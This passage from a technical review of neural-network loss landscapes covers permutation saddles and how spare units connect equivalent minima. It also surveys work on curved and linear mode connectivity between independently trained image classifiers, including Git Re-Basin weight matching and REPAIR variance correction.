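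A direct test would take the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues in the first few hundred steps and calculate what share of each one moves filters in the same layer apart. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) already tracks individual leading eigenvectors through mini-batch training, and cautions that they can rotate or swap places even when the space they span is stable. Negative directions are even less stable, so the test would need frequent measurements. It would also need a comparison with random directions, because filters that start nearly orthogonal will move apart to some extent along almost any direction.

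## How saddles and low-loss paths connect equivalent minima

If every filter in a layer has its own role, the reordered copies of a minimum are separate points in weight space, but a path that swaps filters one pair at a time can connect any two of them. How much the loss must rise along that path depends mainly on whether the layer has a redundant filter.

### Trading places through a saddle

Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, give a recipe for exchanging two hidden units $l$ and $m$. Start at a minimum and write the incoming weights and bias of unit $m$ as

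$$\vartheta_m = \vartheta_l + \delta e,$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the two units and $e$ is a direction of length 1. Reduce $\delta$ a little, hold it fixed and run gradient descent on everything else, including $e$. Repeat until $\delta = 0$. The two units now compute the same thing, so outgoing weight can move from one to the other at constant loss until both have equal shares. Exchanging their labels then changes nothing, and the path can go back the way it came with the labels swapped. It ends at the other copy.

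At the meeting point, the network has $n$ units but only $n-1$ different ones. Since gradient descent has converged in all other directions, the point is a critical point of the network with one unit fewer, and its loss is no lower than the lowest loss $n-1$ units can achieve. It is also a critical point of the full network, with at most one direction of negative curvature. In the two-kernel edge detector, the kernels meet at the origin, where the loss is 1 and can decrease only if they become different again. In larger networks, the meeting point can also be a local minimum, and the highest point of the path may come earlier.

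After the merger, one of the two units is redundant. Its outgoing weights can be shifted to its duplicate, its incoming weights changed to match those of any other unit, and that unit's outgoing weights shifted to it, all at constant loss. Brea and colleagues prove that every reordering of the layer can be reached in this way from a single merged configuration. The barrier between any two copies is therefore no higher than the peak loss on the lowest-loss path to a merger, even if the copies differ in the order of all their units.

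They tested the method on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units each. They trained a teacher network on MNIST, then started a student from the teacher's weights and trained it to keep reproducing the teacher's outputs while two units in its second hidden layer merged. In most runs the loss rose steadily until the units merged, so the merging point was a saddle. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and training accuracy hardly fell. The merged units already had similar weight vectors, so these barriers are probably lower than those for a typical pair, but the lowest barrier is the one that matters for connecting the equivalent minima.

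### One spare unit removes the barrier

Suppose a task needs exactly two hidden units, with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. A network with three units can compute the same function in two ways. Either the third unit has zero outgoing weights and arbitrary incoming weights $x$, or two units have the same incoming weights and their outgoing weights add up to the required total. The possible arrangements of incoming weights are:

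- zero output: $(w_1,w_2,x)$, $(w_2,w_1,x)$, $(w_1,x,w_2)$, $(w_2,x,w_1)$, $(x,w_1,w_2)$, $(x,w_2,w_1)$
- duplicate: $(w_1,w_1,w_2)$, $(w_1,w_2,w_1)$, $(w_2,w_1,w_1)$, $(w_2,w_2,w_1)$, $(w_2,w_1,w_2)$, $(w_1,w_2,w_2)$

Each arrangement is a flat set of minima (an affine subspace), because either $x$ or the division of the outgoing weights is free. The sets also touch. If $x$ moves to $w_1$, the point lies in a zero-output set and a duplicate set at once. Each of the 12 sets touches two others in this way, and together they form a ring. Going halfway round it exchanges the two necessary units:

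| Move | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $w_1,\;w_2,\;x$ | $a_1,\;a_2,\;0$ |
| Turn unit 3 into a copy of unit 1 | $w_1,\;w_2,\;w_1$ | $a_1,\;a_2,\;0$ |
| Shift $a_1$ from unit 1 to unit 3 | $w_1,\;w_2,\;w_1$ | $0,\;a_2,\;a_1$ |
| Turn unit 1 into a copy of unit 2 | $w_2,\;w_2,\;w_1$ | $0,\;a_2,\;a_1$ |
| Shift $a_2$ from unit 2 to unit 1 | $w_2,\;w_2,\;w_1$ | $a_2,\;0,\;a_1$ |
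| Turn unit 2 into a copy of unit 3 | $w_2,\;w_1,\;w_1$ | $a_2,\;0,\;a_1$ |
| Shift $a_1$ from unit 3 to unit 2 | $w_2,\;w_1,\;w_1$ | $a_2,\;a_1,\;0$ |

Unit 3 can then return to $x$. The output stays the same throughout because each move changes either the incoming weights of a unit with zero outgoing weights or how two identical units split a fixed total of outgoing weights.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove the general theorem. Suppose a network with hidden layers of $r_1, r_2, \dots$ units reaches zero loss at a single point, apart from reorderings of the units within each layer, and cannot reach zero loss if any unit is removed. Then its minima are $r_1!\,r_2!\cdots$ isolated points. Adding one unit to every hidden layer joins them into one connected set.

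The wider network may have other minima outside this set. Şimşek and colleagues rule them out for certain smooth activation functions when the data cover the whole input space, but they cite a finite dataset on which a ReLU network with more units than it needs still has isolated global minima. Training may also fail to reach a connected set of minima. When the teacher had 4 hidden units, students with 5 reached zero loss from only a fraction of 50 random starts, while students with 45 did so every time.

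### Counting minima and saddles as the layer grows

Spare units multiply the saddles as well as the minima. A critical point of a network with $r$ hidden units reappears in a network with $m$ units as

$$G(r,m) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (-1)^{r-i}\binom{r}{i}\,i^m$$

separate flat sets of critical points. This is the number of ways to assign $m$ units to $r$ roles with no role left empty. If $r^*$ units are just enough for zero loss, the number $T(r^*,m)$ of flat sets of minima is larger than $G(r^*,m)$, because minima can also contain units with no net output. At a critical point with positive loss, such a unit would generally have a nonzero gradient on its outgoing weights, since using it could reduce the error.

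With one spare unit, the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues reduce to

$$T(r^*,r^*+1) = (r^*+1)!\;\frac{r^*+2}{2},$$

which gives 12 for $r^*=2$ and 60 for $r^*=3$. For $r^*=30$, each distinct critical point of the 29-unit network produces about 6.6 times as many flat sets as there are flat sets of minima. In general, for a fixed number of spare units, the ratio for networks with $k$ units too few grows like $(r^*)^k$.

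In very wide layers, the sets of minima outnumber the sets of saddles. If the smaller networks don't have too many distinct critical points of their own, the ratio of all these saddle sets to the minimum sets is at most $(1-1/r^*)^m$, which is about 0.00004 for $r^*=30$ and $m=300$. Extra depth increases the imbalance, whichever type is more numerous, because the counts for separate layers multiply.

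These ratios compare counts of sets with different dimensions, so they don't give the probability that a training run meets a saddle. The experiments are consistent with them, though. In narrow networks trained on MNIST, the gradient shrank and then grew again, as expected near a saddle, while in the widest networks it dipped only briefly.

### From units to filters

Both papers study fully connected layers, but the moves in the table also work for convolutional filters because the next layer sums over its input channels. In PyTorch's example layer, a filter whose outgoing weights are all zero has 145 parameters that can change without affecting the network's output.

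A spare filter also connects some equivalent minima that are not reorderings of each other. If the pattern in a filter can shift exactly within its kernel, a spare filter can hold the shifted version. The spare filter's outgoing weights can then rise from zero to their shifted values while the original filter's outgoing weights fall to zero in proportion, which keeps the output constant. The same method connects a batch-normalised filter to its negated copy. In a residual network, the channel must be spare in every block that shares the channel order.

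The counts $T$ and $G$ do not apply directly to ReLU networks, which Şimşek and colleagues exclude because rescaling turns each isolated minimum into a continuous family. The connecting moves still work with ReLU because they preserve the network's output for any activation function.

Weight decay complicates this, because turning a spare filter into a copy of another increases the penalty. With ReLU and no batch normalisation, a different path keeps the penalty constant. The spare filter's weights all start at zero. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the original filter's incoming and outgoing weights are scaled by $\sqrt{1-s}$, while the spare filter's weights are set to $\sqrt{s}$ times the original values. The two filters then contribute $1-s$ and $s$ times the original amount to both the output and the penalty, so both totals stay constant. Reordered copies of a minimum therefore stay connected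 at constant loss even with weight decay, provided that the minimum leaves one filter at zero.

### Curved paths between separately trained image networks

Two networks trained from different random weights are not, in general, reordered copies of each other, so the spare-unit theorem doesn't show whether a low-loss path connects them. In 2018 two groups independently found such paths.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fixed the two trained networks, $w_A$ and $w_B$, as the ends of a curve whose shape depends on one adjustable point $w_C$:

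$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\,w_A + t^2\,w_B + 2t(1-t)\,w_C,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At each step they picked a random $t$, computed the loss of the network at $w(t)$ and moved $w_C$ to reduce it. The table gives the highest training loss, including weight decay, on the straight line and on the curve.

| Network | Dataset | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
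| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

Test error reached 90%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes, at the worst point on the straight line between the two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The low-loss curve between them was only 1.55 times as long as the line. These networks have curved but not linear mode connectivity, at least without reordering one network's filters to match the other's.

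More than one low-loss curve can connect the same two minima. Two paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, each with a single sharp bend and found from different seeds, had bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. This looks more like a broad region of low loss than a narrow tunnel.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two minima and moved each one downhill, but only perpendicular to the chain, so that it could not slide towards the ends. Where the loss between two neighbours was still too high, they inserted another network. They had ten minima for each architecture and could also join paths. If one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, the barrier between A and C is no higher than the higher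 of the two paths' barriers.

On CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.375 at the minima to 0.433 at the highest point of the path for a convolutional network with one layer of 48 channels, from 0.0162 to 0.0324 for ResNet-20, and from 0.0022 to 0.0141 for ResNet-56. The ResNet-56 barrier is tiny next to an untrained network's loss of about 2.3, but the loss at its highest point is more than six times the loss at the minima, so whether the path counts as "essentially flat" depends on the comparison. An ordinary training run first got below the highest point's loss at epoch 85 of 136. On CIFAR-100, the loss for ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298. The search gives only upper bounds on the barriers, so paths with lower barriers may exist. Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink with depth and width, which holds broadly, although ResNet-56 had higher barriers than ResNet-44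 on both datasets.

Constant accuracy along a path would be weaker evidence than constant loss. Garipov and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without batch normalisation, shrinking all the weights towards zero, with the biases scaled to match, leaves the predicted classes unchanged until the weights reach zero. Two such paths join any pair of networks through the origin, but the loss rises substantially along them.

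The curves they found connect minima that are equivalent only in loss, and do not merely follow symmetries. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the curve with those of a network further along. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, this reduced the test error as much as averaging the two ends did, which would not happen if nearby points on the curve computed the same function.

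### When symmetry decides whether minima are connected

Theory does not yet fully explain these experiments. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, still call mode connectivity largely a theoretical conjecture. They count the connected pieces of the set of minima exactly, but only for networks without activation functions.

When the product of $l$ square weight matrices must equal a given invertible matrix, $l-1$ of them can be any invertible matrices, and these determine the last one. Invertible matrices form two separate pieces, one with positive determinant and one with negative, because the determinant must pass through zero on any continuous path between them. The minima therefore form $2^{l-1}$ pieces, whatever the width. Swapping two hidden units changes the sign of a determinant, which moves the network to a different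 piece. If each layer has at least two units, one network's hidden units can always be reordered to put it in the same piece as another network.

A shortcut can reduce the number of pieces. With three single weights and the condition $w_3w_2w_1 = 1$, the pair $(w_1,w_2)$ can be anywhere off the two axes, which leaves four quadrants. With a shortcut around the first two weights, the condition is $w_3(w_2w_1+1)=1$, and $(w_1,w_2)$ only has to avoid the hyperbola $w_1w_2=-1$, which divides the plane into three regions.

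These networks have no spare units, and the argument depends on matrix symmetries that ReLU breaks, so the counts do not apply to image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result, that if rescaling is a symmetry, the barrier on the straight line between two connected minima can be arbitrarily high. In the toy model $y=w_1w_2x$, the loss halfway between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is about 300, but it is zero along the hyperbola that joins them. The barrier is bounded if the weights are bounded, and in practice weight decay discourages such unequal weights.

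### Lower barriers and larger sets in wide networks

*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves a bound on the loss barrier between two minima. It covers networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, incoming weight vectors of length at most 1, and a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights. Starting from one minimum, a path merges units that point in nearly the same direction and places a small reference network in the units this frees. It then moves the output weights over to the reference network. A second path does the same from the other minimum, and the two meet at the reference network. Wider layers have lower barriers because they have more units in the same range of directions, so merging units raises the loss less.

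If two networks with $n \ge 2$ inputs and $m$ units both have loss below a fixed level, a path connects them along which the loss exceeds that level by at most a constant times $m^{-1/(n-1)}$. The level must be above the lowest loss that networks of any width can approach. For paths between the best solutions at each width, the bound shrinks as $m^{-1/(n+1)}$. Both bounds shrink slowly unless $n$ is small. With 9 inputs, as for a 3 by 3 patch of one channel, halving the first bound takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many units. Actual barriers may fall much faster, but the bound cannot explain the flat paths in image networks.

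Baturin also compared paths between trained networks with 1, 2 or 4 inputs. For 720 pairs at widths of 16 and above, the loss along the better of two constructed paths rose at most 0.000017 above the chosen level, while along straight lines it rose by 0.003 to 0.096. From width 32 on, the penalty had created at least four spare units with zero output weight in every network during training, so the path needed no mergers.

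Extra width may also make minima easier to reach by enlarging the set they form. A symmetry orbit is the set of all weight settings that symmetries can turn into one another, and each new unit adds ways to divide roles and so extends the orbit. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, consider the probability $P_n$ that a randomly initialised network with $n$ hidden units starts within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a global minimum, and derive

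$$\frac{P_{n+1}}{P_n} \;\ge\; 0.156\,\|w^{\text{out}}\|_1\,(n+1)^2\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{C}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\|w^{\text{out}}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the teacher's outgoing weights, and $C$ limits how steeply the loss rises along the new flat direction. If both equal 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the right-hand side exceeds 1 once there are about 15 units, so each additional unit raises the probability.

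The gain comes from the additional flat directions, not a wider valley. Splitting a unit's outgoing weights evenly between two copies leaves the valley's volume across the flat directions unchanged, and a 90:10 split reduces it to about 78%. Sareen and colleagues suggest that the additional flat directions favour simple functions, which need few units and leave more spare.

The bound covers one input and one output, although they expect the argument to extend to more. It also applies to the start of training, and training moves the weights a long way from there. Even when the ratio is above 1, the probability can remain negligible. They trained convolutional students with 32 to 256 channels to reproduce a 32-channel teacher's outputs on CIFAR-10. The wider students had smaller top Hessian eigenvalues and converged in fewer steps. This supports their separate result that splitting units can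 produce minima with more even curvature, but the experiments did not measure the volume of the minima.

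## Testing whether separate training runs reach the same minimum

Low-loss curves connect separately trained image networks, but the straight line between two of them usually crosses a barrier of high loss. Much of that barrier may come from the arbitrary order of the filters. If filter 7 in one network has the same role as filter 20 in the other, the line mixes unrelated filters, and reordering one network's filters should lower the barrier.

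### Why the average of two perfect copies can fail

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier between two weight settings as

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big],$$

the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the level interpolated from its ends. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the plain average of the two end losses instead. If the loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, their formula gives a barrier of ½ and this one gives none.

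A layer with two filters is enough to produce a barrier between exact copies. Let network A have the filters $[1,-1]$ and $[-1,1]$, which respond to falling and rising brightness, and let the next layer add the two channels. If $d$ is the difference between neighbouring pixels, the output is $\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d) = |d|$. Network B has the same filters in the opposite order and computes the same function. Averaging the weights turns both filters into $[0,0]$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every image. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way from A to B, the output is $|1-2\alpha|\,|d|$ and the mean squared error is

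$$\big(1-|1-2\alpha|\big)^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

Swapping B's two filters makes the networks identical, and the barrier disappears.

### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that one can reorder the units of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. All these solutions would then lie in one basin. The conjecture applies only above some unspecified width and only to solutions that SGD is likely to reach. They leave out rescaling because SGD tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, whereas every order of the units is equally likely. The solutions need not compute the same function.

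Entezari and colleagues proved a version of this for untrained networks. Given two random ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units, the hidden units of one can be reordered so that interpolating the weights gives an output within about $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ of the interpolation of the two networks' outputs. With 9 inputs, halving this bound requires $2^{22}$ (about four million) times as many units. The proof does not extend to trained weights.

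They first measured barriers without any reordering. On CIFAR-10, the training error between two VGG-16 or two ResNet-18 networks rose by about 0.90, to the level of random guessing. Networks with only two convolutional layers, of 1,024 channels each, had a barrier of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on MNIST. In shallow networks, the barrier grew with width, peaked near the size at which the network could just fit the training data, and then shrank. Adding layers made the barrier much higher. Zhan, Li and Wu show in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that, in a teacher-student model with two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier remaining after reordering follows a double-descent curve as the student gets wider.

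Finding the right order was harder. Even with one hidden layer, trying every order is practical only up to about 16 units, which can be ordered in $2\times10^{13}$ ways. Entezari and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, a random search. It lowered the barriers for shallow networks on the easier datasets, but not for deep networks.

They also made an indirect comparison by randomly shuffling the units of a single trained network, which produced a set of networks that some reordering certainly connects. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers within such shuffled sets closely resembled those between separate runs, both before and after the search. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result could occur if there were several families of minima that no reordering can join, because barriers exist both within and between families. The objection seems right. Similar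 barriers are consistent with the conjecture, but only an order that removes the barrier between separate runs would be direct evidence for it.

### Matching filters by their weights

*Git Re-Basin* supplied such orders in 2022. Its main method, weight matching, reorders network B so that its weights are as close as possible to network A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the squared distance $\|\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\|^2$ is the same as maximising the dot product $\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B)$.

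Ainsworth and colleagues write the method out for fully connected layers, in which each unit has one row of incoming weights. A convolutional filter enters in the same way if one strings all its slices together into a single row. In the notation for two adjacent layers, with incoming filters $W$ and next-layer filters $V$, the score for putting B's filter $j$ in the place of A's filter $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = b^A_i b^B_j + \sum_{k,u} W^A_{i,k}(u)\,W^B_{j,\sigma(k)}(u) + \sum_{m,v} V^A_{m,i}(v)\,V^B_{\tau(m),j}(v),$$

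where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are the current orders of B's previous and next layers. The score is high if the two filters look for similar patterns in matching channels and the next layer uses their responses in similar ways. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with B's filters in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random and compute its table of scores, with the order of every other layer fixed.
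3. Find the order $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$, and apply it to that layer.
4. Do the same for the remaining hidden layers, then repeat the whole sweep until the orders stop changing.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem: choose one entry from each row and each column of the table so that their sum is as large as possible. Taking the largest entry first can go wrong. In the table

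$$\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&1\end{pmatrix},$$

it gives 10 + 1 = 11, while the other choice gives 18. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, so PyTorch's example layer needs a 33 by 33 table and not a search through all $33! \approx 9\times10^{36}$ orders. In a residual network, all the layers that share a channel order need a joint assignment, which one can find by adding up their tables.

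No step lowers the total dot product, and there are finitely many orders, so the sweeps eventually end. They may end at an order that can't be improved by changing one layer, but could be improved by changing several together. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best order for all layers jointly is NP-hard, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best (assuming P ≠ NP). In practice the method is fast, taking 33 seconds for a ResNet-50 on a single graphics processor.

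### Matching filters by their responses

Activation matching compares how the filters in two networks respond to the same training images. It correlates every channel in network A with every channel in network B, then pairs the channels so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) uses this version. Ainsworth and colleagues instead minimise the squared differences between responses, and report that correlations work equally well.

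A channel's response to an image does not depend on the order of the channels in earlier layers, so activation matching can treat each layer as a separate assignment problem and solve it exactly. Rescaling a filter changes the scores in weight matching but not the correlations in activation matching. However, activation matching needs data. Neither method shifts patterns inside their kernels, so both can miss a pair of filters that differ only by a shift.

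A third method, the straight-through estimator, trains the order to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results in *Git Re-Basin*, but only by a fairly small margin, and it took much more computation.

### How width affects the barrier

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a clear barrier remained after weight matching at ordinary width. It shrank as the layers became wider and reached zero in the widest ResNets, which was the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity between independently trained ResNets. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) put the necessary width at 4 times the standard for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet-20. A ResNet-20 that wide has about a thousand times as many weights as the standard one.

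On ImageNet, matching two standard ResNet-50s lowered the barrier by 67% compared with no reordering, but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures for networks early in training, for VGGs on MNIST, and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. ConvNeXt relies on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single input channel. This ties the order of the outputs to the order of the inputs, which leaves fewer permutations to choose from.

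In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers between ResNet-20s of standard and double width after weight matching.

### Averaged channels lose their variance

The CIFAR-10 networks in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, aligned networks often had a high barrier even when they were wide. Jordan and colleagues traced much of this barrier to a statistical effect of averaging.

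Suppose two matched channels in the first layer have responses $X_1$ and $X_2$ before the activation function, with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$. The averaged filter has the response $(X_1+X_2)/2$, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

If the channels match perfectly, $\rho=1$ and the variance does not change. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of only about 0.4 after matching, which reduces the variance by 30%. The calculation is exact only in the first layer, but if every layer lost 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. In the averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of its normal value. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, it was almost zero, so the output hardly depended on the input.

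REPAIR rescales and shifts each channel of the interpolated network to give it the mean and standard deviation

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X_1]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_2], \qquad (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{std}(X_1)+\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(X_2).$$

With a correlation of 0.4, the first layer's responses at the midpoint must be scaled up by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.7}\approx1.2$. For deeper layers, Jordan and colleagues measure the correction by passing about 5,000 training images through the averaged network. They can then build the correction into the weights and biases of the preceding filters, so the network keeps its original architecture. The table shows the test accuracy halfway between two aligned networks.

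| Network | Dataset | Normalisation | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | batch | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times width | CIFAR-10 | batch | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times width | CIFAR-10 | layer | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | batch | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | batch | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | batch | below 1% | 64.2% |

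The original ResNet-18s reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the remaining barrier was about 1.5 percentage points. On ImageNet it was still 20.1 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the double-width version. REPAIR also removed most of the effect of depth. Among VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the correction and was small and roughly constant after it.

Layer normalisation standardises the responses to each image separately, in both training and testing, which probably stops the losses from compounding. Batch normalisation instead uses stored averages, which come from the original networks and no longer fit the averaged one. This explains why earlier researchers failed to connect standard ResNets with methods as strong as those in *Git Re-Basin*.

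Jordan and colleagues concede that rescaling takes the network off the straight line between the two aligned solutions, but they may concede too much for batch-normalised networks. If batch normalisation follows every convolution, correcting only the convolutions' outputs is equivalent to recomputing the stored averages. Those averages are not trained weights and play no part in training, so the corrected loss is close to the one SGD would have encountered at that point on the line. With only this correction, the midpoint between two ResNet-50s has an accuracy of 53.2%. Also correcting the outputs of the residual blocks adds 3.3 points.

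### Pairs, triples and a common order

Even if each pair of networks can be aligned so that the barrier between them is low, the networks may not all lie in one basin. If we reorder B and C to match A, the lines from A to B and from A to C may both be flat while the line from B to C has a barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak connectivity, in which each pair may need its own permutation, from strong connectivity, in which one permutation per network works for all pairs. It concludes that the existing evidence supported only the weak form. For three networks, barriers fell as width increased, which is the first sign that the strong form may hold under some conditions.

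The same work found that a single permutation can align two networks at every step of training and as both are progressively pruned. The correspondence between the networks' units therefore seems to last through much of training, although it is hard to find by weight matching early on.

### Very wide networks without reordering

In October 2025, Ito and colleagues tested whether wide networks are easier to align because they offer more permutations to choose from. They averaged independently trained networks without first permuting their units to align them, using three pairs for each setting, and found that accuracy at the midpoint rose steadily with width. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 of 16 times the standard width lost only 1.3 ± 1.6 percentage points, and a ResNet-20 of 32 times the standard width lost 2.7 ± 1.5. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did not reduce accuracy.

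Accuracy was nearly flat along the straight line in weight space, but the loss was too high at the midpoint until Ito and colleagues multiplied the class scores by a constant, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images. This scaling changes the network's confidence but not its predicted classes. On the other images, the corrected loss was also nearly flat, with barriers of 0.066 for VGG-11 and 0.087 for ResNet-20.

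Spare filters show how this can happen. Suppose a task needs one filter, with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, and the layer has room for two. Network A has the filter in the first place and zeros in the second, and network B has it the other way round. Their average has two filters with weights $w/2$ and $v/2$, and computes

$$2\cdot\tfrac{v}{2}\max\big(0,\tfrac12\,w\cdot x\big) = \tfrac12\,v\max(0,w\cdot x).$$

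The output has the right shape but half the right size. The filters do not interfere with each other, unlike those in the two-filter example, where both places were in use.

Ito and colleagues propose a general form of this for layer $\ell$:

$$f_\ell\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) = \lambda^\ell f_\ell(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)^\ell f_\ell(\theta_B).$$

Under the formula, the midpoint between two 11-layer networks would have class scores equal to the average of the two networks' scores divided by 1,024. The merged network would choose the same classes as an ensemble of the two but with almost no confidence, which is why rescaling the scores helps. In the widest networks, the merged outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as the averaged outputs. The formula requires that each network's weights barely respond to the other's features, which is plausible if each network uses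 only a few of the many available directions. When weaker weight decay made the networks use more directions, the formula no longer held and the line was no longer flat.

This weakens the case that a flat line between two networks shows they are reordered copies. Very wide networks can be connected because their features don't interfere with each other, whether or not those features are the same. However, one result from the same experiments is hard to reconcile with *Git Re-Basin*. Weight matching gave larger accuracy barriers (7.0 ± 3.7 points for VGG-11 and 5.1 ± 2.9 for ResNet-20) than no reordering. With only three merges per setting, this is not strong evidence that matching hurts, but it does show that making networks 32 times wider doesn't guarantee a zero barrier after matching.

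### Fixing the roles of filters in advance

One could also test the role of permutation symmetry by removing it from the architecture. If each filter had the same role in every run, separately trained networks would need no alignment. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, examined networks whose layers have the weights

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D\odot W,$$

where $W$ is trainable, $F$ and $D$ are fixed and the same in every run, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In one version, $F$ is zero and $D$ switches off a different set of weights for each unit. No two units are then interchangeable in the strict sense.

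Networks of this kind still had high barriers without alignment, and alignment lowered those barriers about as well as in ordinary networks. This happens because real images are redundant. A unit with no connection to a certain pixel can often get nearly the same information from neighbouring pixels, so two units with different connections can still learn nearly the same function on real images. The symmetry therefore still holds approximately on the data, although the architecture no longer guarantees it.

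Large fixed weights in $F$ worked better. They let one unit compute some features with smaller trainable weights than another unit would need. Fully connected networks on MNIST then had low barriers without alignment, as did ResNets on CIFAR-10 to some extent. The effect also depended on the data. In synthetic tests with 64 hidden units, the midpoint of two networks was less accurate than the two networks were on average. The gap was 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32. Bürgin and colleagues explain this by the distances between the units' fixed parts. For $m$ units and data with $k$ dimensions, the smallest distance is at least of order $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$. With 64 units, this bound is 0.02 for 2 dimensions, 1.0 for 8 and 4.4 for 32, up to a constant factor.

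Fixing the filters' roles lowers the barrier, but the order of the filters may not have been the main obstacle. Large fixed weights also mean that training changes each unit relatively little, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that a layer's response then becomes almost linear along the path, which would also shrink the barrier. They also prove that networks with roles fixed this way cannot learn certain functions well.

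### Accuracy peaks near the ends of the line

Kiss and colleagues looked at the best point on the line instead of the worst. They trained 100 ResNet-20s at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs, aligned the networks in each pair by weight matching, and measured CIFAR-10 accuracy along the line between them. Accuracy rose slightly at first, peaked about a tenth of the way from either end, and fell towards the midpoint. They call this a "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although the peaks are close to the ends of the line.

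At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network after alignment raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without alignment, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step of the same length in a random direction made no difference. The gain was smaller at 8 and 4 times the standard width (0.12 and 0.05 points) and negligible in narrower networks. The gain was therefore specific to the direction of the aligned network, which is some evidence that matching pairs up filters with related roles.

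The step does not seem to transfer the partner's specific answers, though. It corrected about 60 of the 10,000 test images per pair. On average, the new answer matched the partner's top prediction for 40.7 of those images, but it matched the top prediction of an unrelated third network for 39.3. One would also not expect two peaks with a dip between them from a single convex bowl, where the best point would lie somewhere between the ends and performance would get steadily worse on either side. These measurements are of test accuracy, not training loss, so they don't rule out a common basin, but they suggest that even well-aligned networks are not simply two points on the slopes of the same bowl.

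### What a failed alignment shows

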